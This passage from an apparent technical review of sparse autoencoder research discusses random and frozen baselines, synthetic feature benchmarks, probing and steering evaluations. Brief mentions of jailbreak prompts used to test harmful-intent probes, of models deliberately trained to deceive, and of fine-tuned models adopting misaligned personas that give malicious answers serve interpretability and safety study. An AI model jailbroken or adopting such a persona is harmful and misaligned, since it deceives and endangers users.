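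When a latent fails to fire, a more general one may have fired instead, so the SAE hasn't necessarily lost the content. But anyone using the "Olympic athletes" latent as a detector would miss the Cyrillic sentence, and they couldn't have predicted this from the description or from a score computed on mostly English text. Karne proposes drawing the example passages from several languages when writing descriptions, but has not tested whether this helps.

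## Random baselines and synthetic data with known features

An SAE can score well on a repeatable test without having learned anything about the subject model. A *null test* checks for this by running the same test on a system that could not have learned the features. If that system scores just as high, a high score is not evidence of learning. DeepMind's JumpReLU study included a small null test, in which an SAE with random weights had a mean interpretability score clearly above zero.

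Researchers can randomize either the subject model or the SAE, since both are trained. They can also replace the language model's activations with synthetic ones, whose features they know because they chose them.

### Subject models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

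- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by Gaussian noise, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it stood before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector each time a token occurs

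The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with k = 32. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the latent.

Random models scored much closer to trained models than to the control, and the same was true of most reconstruction measures. For the trained version of the largest model, interpretability scores seemed to decline in the later layers.

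Random weights don't remove the structure of the text. Each token still enters the model as a fixed vector, which the residual stream carries forward. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for the word "bank", and the description "the word 'bank'" will predict it very well. The control breaks the link between tokens and vectors, so it removes the structure of the text as well as anything the model learned. A model with random weights can therefore be closer to the trained model than to this control without being very similar to the trained model.

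Heap and colleagues show with a little algebra how random layers can preserve sparse structure. Suppose that an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

Applying a random linear map W to the data leaves the same few features active but changes their directions from D to WD, so an SAE may still be able to find them. In a toy example, a random network with a ReLU seemed to make the sparse structure clearer. The experiments don't establish whether preserving or amplifying this structure matters more in random transformers.

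The entropy of each latent's activation across different tokens did distinguish trained models from random ones. This entropy is zero if the latent fires on only one token, and 3 bits if its activation is spread equally over eight. In trained models, it rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents were mostly detectors for one or a few tokens.

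According to a reply to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers thought the results were valid but partly due to the pipeline that describes and scores the latents. The paper's claim has also narrowed. It was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the ICLR 2026 abstract of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* limits the similarity to "many settings".

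The experiment shows that a high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Someone making that claim needs to show that the latents are more than token detectors, or that the model uses them. The experiment doesn't show that latents from trained models are meaningless, since a trained model may well represent the current token.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

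Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained subject model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used three baselines:

1. **Frozen decoder.** The decoder columns keep their random starting directions, and the encoder trains normally.
2. **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only its firing thresholds and its decoder.
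3. **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each decoder column can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder trains normally.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. These are the results at an L0 of 160:

| | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Single-latent probing (BatchTopK) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
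|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The BatchTopK SAE with a soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Half of the test passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some of the best latents were easy to recognize. Examples from the restricted SAEs include latents for future deadlines and for words expressing kindness.

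According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and causal editing, but no single baseline matches them on all three. The probing figure, 0.69, comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing figure, 0.73, comes from the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues also tested for significance across three layers in two models, with three training runs per SAE. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

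Some of the ties on RAVEL occurred because the test barely worked. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every attribute it was meant to preserve. On Llama 3 8B, one JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. The results at layer 12 of Gemma are more informative, because full training raised the score well above 0.5 and freezing the decoder removed most of that gain.

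Comparison with random baselines casts more doubt on probing. The fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder differ by only 0.03, less than Chanin's audit found necessary for a reliable comparison. But a frozen decoder is the wrong baseline for probing, which depends only on when latents fire. That is determined by the encoder, which was still trained. The frozen encoder is a better baseline, and the fully trained SAE beat it by 0.08. The frozen encoder still scored 0.64, well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by accident.

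The frozen decoder in the table is also only partly random, because its directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. They therefore favor the directions in which those activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, a BatchTopK SAE's explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

### How much a cosine of 0.8 allows

The soft-frozen decoder came closest to full training on three of the four measures, so the argument depends heavily on whether it could learn features. Korznikov and colleagues chose it because SAEs seemed to improve quickly while their decoders hardly moved. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most decoder columns were still close to their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs reduce error by slightly adjusting random directions rather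 than by discovering features, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

A cosine of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it leaves a large perpendicular component. If a column starts at r and both vectors have length one, it can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to r. A column can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whichever feature reduces the error most. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

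A latent with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature can explain 0.6², or 36%, of the feature's squared length by itself, while the best random direction explains less than 1%. Two such latents for the same feature, if they started from perpendicular directions, together explain 53% because their unwanted parts partly average out. An SAE with 160 active latents can form many such combinations.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint does prevent feature learning. They calculate that an arbitrary feature has less than a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction. This rules out a close match between a latent and a feature, but not a similarity of 0.6. Chanin's synthetic audit had already shown that directions about this accurate can give almost perfect probing scores.

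Their own experiment with tighter limits also suggests that the permitted movement matters. These are BatchTopK SAEs at the same layer and L0, all starting from uniformly random directions:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest perpendicular component | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
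| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting decoder directions move to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their initial values closes 84% of the gap in explained variance between a frozen and an unrestricted decoder, and the whole gap on RAVEL. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore better described as an SAE with imprecise directions than as one that could not have learned. Its scores show that interpretability and editing tests tolerate a good deal of imprecision, which is a weakness if they are used to certify that a latent's direction is correct.

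Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation, not a rejection of SAEs, and propose that anyone introducing a new method also train all three baselines. This would be useful if people reported each baseline separately.

### Recovering features that researchers chose

With synthetic data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. The features occurred independently. The SAEs matched the data, with one latent per feature and an L0 of 20.

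| Method | Features recovered, all equally frequent | Features recovered, frequencies varying widely |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the first setting, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The three unsuccessful methods still explained about 67% of the variance. In the second setting, the rarest features occurred about once in 300,000 activations. All four methods explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent.

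These data have 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features together produce interference of about 0.45 along any other feature's direction, nearly half the strength of a feature that is present. A linear encoder will therefore respond as strongly to dozens of the 3,180 absent features as to a typical present one. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smaller toy models, which had far less interference, BatchTopK recovered every feature at the right L0.

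Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because a fixed number of active latents leaves less freedom to find alternative solutions. This is plausible but not obvious, since the true number of active features varied between samples and BatchTopK can follow that variation. On Gemma's activations, the frozen versions of TopK were as competitive as those of the other methods, so the researchers regard TopK's lead on the synthetic data as an artifact of that data's simplicity.

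### A larger synthetic benchmark

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built to compare SAE methods, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. The most common features start with a firing probability of 40% and the rarest with 0.05%. 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only with its parent and siblings never fire together. The features also have weak random correlations.

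The average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that this is comparable to the similarity if a model the size of Gemma 2 2B had a billion features. In the 100-dimensional test, the average is roughly 0.36.

The researchers recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents to represent every feature. They trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on 200 million samples each, with five random seeds at each L0. Matryoshka latents matched and detected the true features best. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed similarly. The ranking held when the researchers varied the correlations and the depth of the trees, though L1 SAEs matched the features best when feature strengths varied widely.

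The best Matryoshka SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88 as a detector. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in SAE methods, because the data consist of linear features by design. That is right for these data, though the narrow dictionary also encourages latents to mix features. The benchmark cannot show whether language model activations also consist of linear features. It is most useful for ruling out methods, since a method that fails on data built from linear features is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

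### Why the two rankings disagree

The two synthetic studies favor different methods. Much of the difference is easy to explain, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include plain TopK, and Matryoshka training has no hierarchy to exploit when features occur independently. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four methods on SynthSAEBench. This is the average similarity between true features and their closest latents:

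| Method | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last on the benchmark where it had previously come first. Several differences in the experiments could be responsible.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used SAEs with 4,096 latents. Korznikov and colleagues say they used the settings from their own synthetic test, which had 3,200 latents. An SAE with so few latents could not reach an average similarity of 0.825 across all 16,384 features, because the features point in such different directions. Either the SAEs were wider or the average covers only some of the features.

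The original study varied L0 from 15 to 45, around the true value of 34. A k of 100 is about three times too high, so latents have to fire when their feature is absent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's initial thresholds and bandwidth for the synthetic data. They also added a separate loss at each nested level of the Matryoshka SAEs to reduce dead latents, because the usual AuxK loss left many latents almost inactive at low L0. Reusing settings from another dataset could have put both methods at a disadvantage.

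The measures also differ, since the original study pairs each latent with a different feature, while the later one lets several features share the same closest latent. Until someone trains all the methods with both sets of settings, neither ranking is a good reason to choose a method for a language model. TopK's large lead over BatchTopK especially deserves replication, because the two methods differ so little.

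### Matching Pursuit and better reconstruction from worse latents

The fifth method in SynthSAEBench replaces the encoder with a stronger search. A *Matching Pursuit* SAE has no encoder matrix and chooses its latents one at a time:

1. Find the decoder column that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that column's contribution.
3. Find the column that best matches what remains, and repeat until k choices have been made.

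Matching Pursuit should help when latents' directions overlap. Suppose two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and only the first one's feature is present, with strength 1. An encoder that compares the activation with both directions at once gets values of 1 and 0.6, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 could activate both latents. Matching Pursuit picks the first latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing for the second to reconstruct.

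On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and no dead latents, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs rose even though their latents matched the true features less well. Explained variance fell for every other method.

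They conclude that the search reduces the error by using accidental overlaps between features. A column that happens to point towards the remainder improves the reconstruction even if its feature is absent. This is another reason to keep the crude encoder that Bricken and colleagues preferred.

### The subject model's own neurons

Another baseline needs no SAE at all. A feed-forward block computes its output by multiplying each neuron's activation by a fixed vector and adding the results, which is also how an SAE's decoder works. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore treated neurons as latents and ran the SAEBench tests on them. They compared the neurons with public SAEs trained on the outputs of the same blocks. These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

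| | Explained variance | Automated interpretability | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE, 16,000 latents | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Neurons with random weights | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

On each test, some version of the neuron baseline comes close to the SAE, but no single version does so on every test. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons nearly closes the gap in interpretability, probably because it removes weak activations that are hard to describe. However, those ten neurons explain only 16% of the variance and do worse on probing. With all the neurons active, the interpretability score is about what a model that always answered "no" would get on SAEBench's usual mix of passages. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

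The row with random weights is a baseline for the others. Random neurons come within 0.05 of the SAE on probing, so most of the probing score doesn't depend on anything the block learned. Random neurons also have almost no absorption (0.007, against 0.087 for the SAE), so a low absorption score alone is not evidence of good features, although Ye and colleagues count the trained neurons' near-zero absorption as an advantage.

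One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing which method had produced them. The rater could interpret 14 of the neurons, 18 when only the ten strongest per token counted, 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. Bricken and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for latents over neurons in their one-layer model. The near-tie between neurons and SAE latents in the new study could hide a sizable difference, since there was one rater and only 50 units per group. The rater also couldn't interpret most of the units of either kind.

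Neurons and latents can score similarly yet represent different things. About 66% of the transcoder's latents had no neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.3, and only 3% had one above 0.9. The transcoder may have separated features that neurons combine, or it may have introduced features that the block does not use. Ye and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their analysis. Superposition predicts many directions that match no single neuron, so the mismatch alone is not a sign of failure.

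## Probing and steering with sparse autoencoders

Neurons and partly random dictionaries score close to trained SAEs on several standard tests, so a good score is hard to interpret. Practical tasks provide another way to evaluate SAEs. If a latent's description is accurate, the latent should detect the described concept in new text and bring it into the model's output when amplified. Other methods can do both, so researchers can check whether using an SAE improves results.

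### Probes built from latents

An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few latents should have fewer such patterns to learn, provided that each latent represents one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks.

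The experiments mainly used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs with 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression on the model's activations and four other standard classifiers. The score was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

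With several SAE probes to choose from, one may beat the baselines on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on separate validation data and then measured it on the test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. They had expected little benefit when data were plentiful and balanced, so they also made the tasks harder:

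| Difficulty | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test text | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

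Validation data would have been misleading for label noise and distribution shift, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression directly. The probe had 16,000 latents available for label noise and 131,000 for distribution shift.

A different SAE would probably not have changed the outcome. Width made little difference, although SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight training methods, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, using SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The newer methods did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

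Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use the whole prompt too, by learning which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

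### When the description is wrong

One of the distribution-shift tasks was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 on French ones. It did not fire on the French translation of the phrase. As with the "Olympic athletes" latent that missed Cyrillic Serbian, the description named the concept but omitted the limits on when the latent fires.

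Other descriptions were wrong about the concept itself. One latent identified items connected with Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), yet its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed this latent.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used a language model to rank eight latents per task by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the least relevant ones. On two of three tasks, this raised AUC on the shifted text by 0.02 to 0.05, far less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem was therefore that relevant latents, like the living-room latent, did not generalize.

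### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting prompts in which the user asks for something harmful, a task with a direct safety use. Their training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are meant to get around a model's refusal training. Others contained harmful text inside an innocent request, such as one to count the words in the text. They tested generalization on different collections, jailbreaks and innocent requests.

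A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on new ones. A probe using only the best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes using five or more latents did nearly as well as the linear probe, but they lost more accuracy on new kinds of prompt, where the researchers had expected SAEs to do better.

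Some of the information was already missing from the SAE's reconstruction. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the activation, but the gap grew to 0.048 on the new prompts.

The SAEs were JumpReLU models from Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries for this chat model have 16,000 or 131,000 latents. Their training text had not included the model's own chat answers, so the team suspected that the SAEs lacked latents specific to conversations. Training them further on such answers closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well. The choice of training text therefore mattered a good deal, and other data might narrow the gap further. Changing the width looks less promising, because it made little difference in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments.

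The linear probe's success shows that Gemma's activations contain the information, but it doesn't explain why the latents fail to isolate it. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a sparse probe could fail even with a perfect SAE. Alternatively, the SAE may lack some relevant directions or have learned them imprecisely. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, so restricting the probe to a few latents wouldn't exclude them.

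The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of its own result and other groups' negative findings on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. It planned instead to compare models before and after training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues still saw some use for SAEs, but they no longer expected them to transform interpretability and thought the field had probably overinvested in them. DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

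### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. The JumpReLU SAEs had 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B.

For detection, each method had to distinguish text containing the concept from other text, including decoys that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, it had to make the chat model include the concept while answering an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

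| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

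"Difference in means" is the simple kind of steering vector that Templeton and colleagues had built from one or two texts, but here it uses 144 labeled examples, which a language model can write for less than a cent per concept.

The last two rows separate the quality of the dictionary from the quality of its descriptions. Choosing the latent with labeled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries usually contained a good detector, but the descriptions often led to a different latent. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to name individual tokens and miss abstract ideas. Still, simple word counts detected the concepts about as well as the latents chosen with labeled examples, so the test doesn't require much understanding of the text.

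Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe is a clearer example, since it had nearly the best detection score but a lower steering score than the SAE. A latent's encoder can detect a concept well even if its decoder steers badly.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering. They distinguish latents that mainly respond to certain input tokens from latents that mainly promote certain output tokens. To tell the two kinds apart, they compute which tokens a latent's decoder direction should promote. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measure how probable the most favored of those tokens becomes. This *output score* requires no data about the concept.

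A latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fired on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". Steering with a layer 22 latent that had an output score of 0.81 produced fluent sentences about hair. In SAEs with 16,000 latents, input-type latents were mostly in the first half of the model and output-type latents mostly in the last third, and few latents were both.

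On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues discarded latents with output scores below 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of that improvement was present before filtering, especially at layer 31. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the LoRA average covers all 500. The filter therefore identifies latents worth steering with, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has no such latent.

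Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated descriptions with labels that people had written. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched latents in 131,000-latent JumpReLU SAEs with the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". The match score is

2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP counts tagged posts that the latent identifies, FP untagged posts that it wrongly flags, and FN tagged posts that it misses. The weight w makes false alarms expensive. If 5% of posts have a tag, one false alarm counts as much as about 53 misses. The researchers kept the 50 best matches per forum, after removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores.

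On several forums, these latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting. Selecting latents without the output score changed the results only modestly. This suggests that a latent with an accurate label often affects the output as the label implies, which is encouraging for interpretability.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because Jørgensen and Hansen reused AxBench's LoRA score, which was measured on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on AxBench's concepts, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The 50 best matches are weak evidence about a typical latent.

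*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the latents with the strongest statistical association with a behavior is suboptimal across several tasks. Latents with directions similar to a trained probe's tended to steer comparably well, so adding them may help. Feature splitting would explain this, because a concept divided among several latents can't be fully controlled through one of them.

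Changing L0 seems unlikely to make SAE steering competitive, since Jørgensen and Hansen got similar results with sparse and dense SAEs. The effect of the training method is less clear because all these AxBench results come from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. Matryoshka training might help with general concepts that ordinary SAEs split or absorb, but SAE steering is far behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it suits production use.

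### Finding what nobody specified

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew the concept in advance and had labeled examples or a written description of it, which a supervised method can use to learn the concept's direction. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for.

Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in their data responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have succeeded by checking punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. These corrections also helped the linear probes, so the published gap understates what the SAE contributed to the project.

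Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used SAE latents to find problems in two datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent that fired mainly on punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts ended with a period more often. In a standard grammar dataset, predictions from a latent in the SAE with 1 million latents repeatedly contradicted labels that turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of the labels as incorrect. On those examples, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression.

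Ordinary probes could have revealed both problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression over a large body of general text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. It also flagged many of the mislabeled sentences. An SAE still has a practical advantage because it separates the difference between two datasets into several latents that researchers can inspect individually, while a probe gives a single direction that may mix them.

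In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to look for the cause of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared latent activations before and after fine-tuning and found several latents that seemed to represent misaligned personas, without having to guess beforehand that a persona was involved. A latent for a toxic persona had the strongest control over the behavior, and its activation helped predict which models would show it. The researchers could test this latent's direction by steering, which gives better evidence than a plausible description.

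SAEs have also occasionally controlled models better than other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment in which, when labeled data were scarce, ablating SAE latents was more effective than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and colleagues consider this a niche case because the concept is simple and an SAE is likely to have a clean latent for it.

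### Qwen-Scope as a development tool

*Qwen-Scope* presents the Qwen Team's TopK SAEs as tools for developing models. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese from the answer. The team also penalized such latents during fine-tuning to reduce unwanted language switching. For reinforcement learning, it amplified latents linked to repetition to produce examples of endless repetition that the model could learn to avoid.

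The toxicity classifier is closer to the probing studies. For each layer, the team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples to select the latents that fired on a larger share of the toxic ones. The classifier labels a text toxic if any selected latent fires on any token. On English text, it reached an F1 score above 0.90 at the best layer, both with 32,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B and with 64,000 on Qwen3-8B. Unlike the living-room latent, the latents selected on English examples also worked well in many other languages, especially in the larger model. A person can trace each decision to a particular latent and token. But selecting the latents requires labels, so a fair test of their value would compare the classifier with a linear probe trained on the same 4,000 examples.

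Another application uses latents to estimate how many questions in a benchmark are redundant. If a few questions already activate most of the latents that the whole benchmark activates, the rest probably test much the same abilities. Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a direct measure of how well small subsets preserve the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. In the same study, MATH, a set of competition problems, activated 63% of the latents that the school-level problems in GSM8K activated, while GSM8K activated only 10% of MATH's.

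This method counts latents without using their descriptions. It could work even if many latents were uninterpretable, so its success is not evidence that they are interpretable. Repeating the analysis with a partly random dictionary would show how much the results depend on what the SAE learned.
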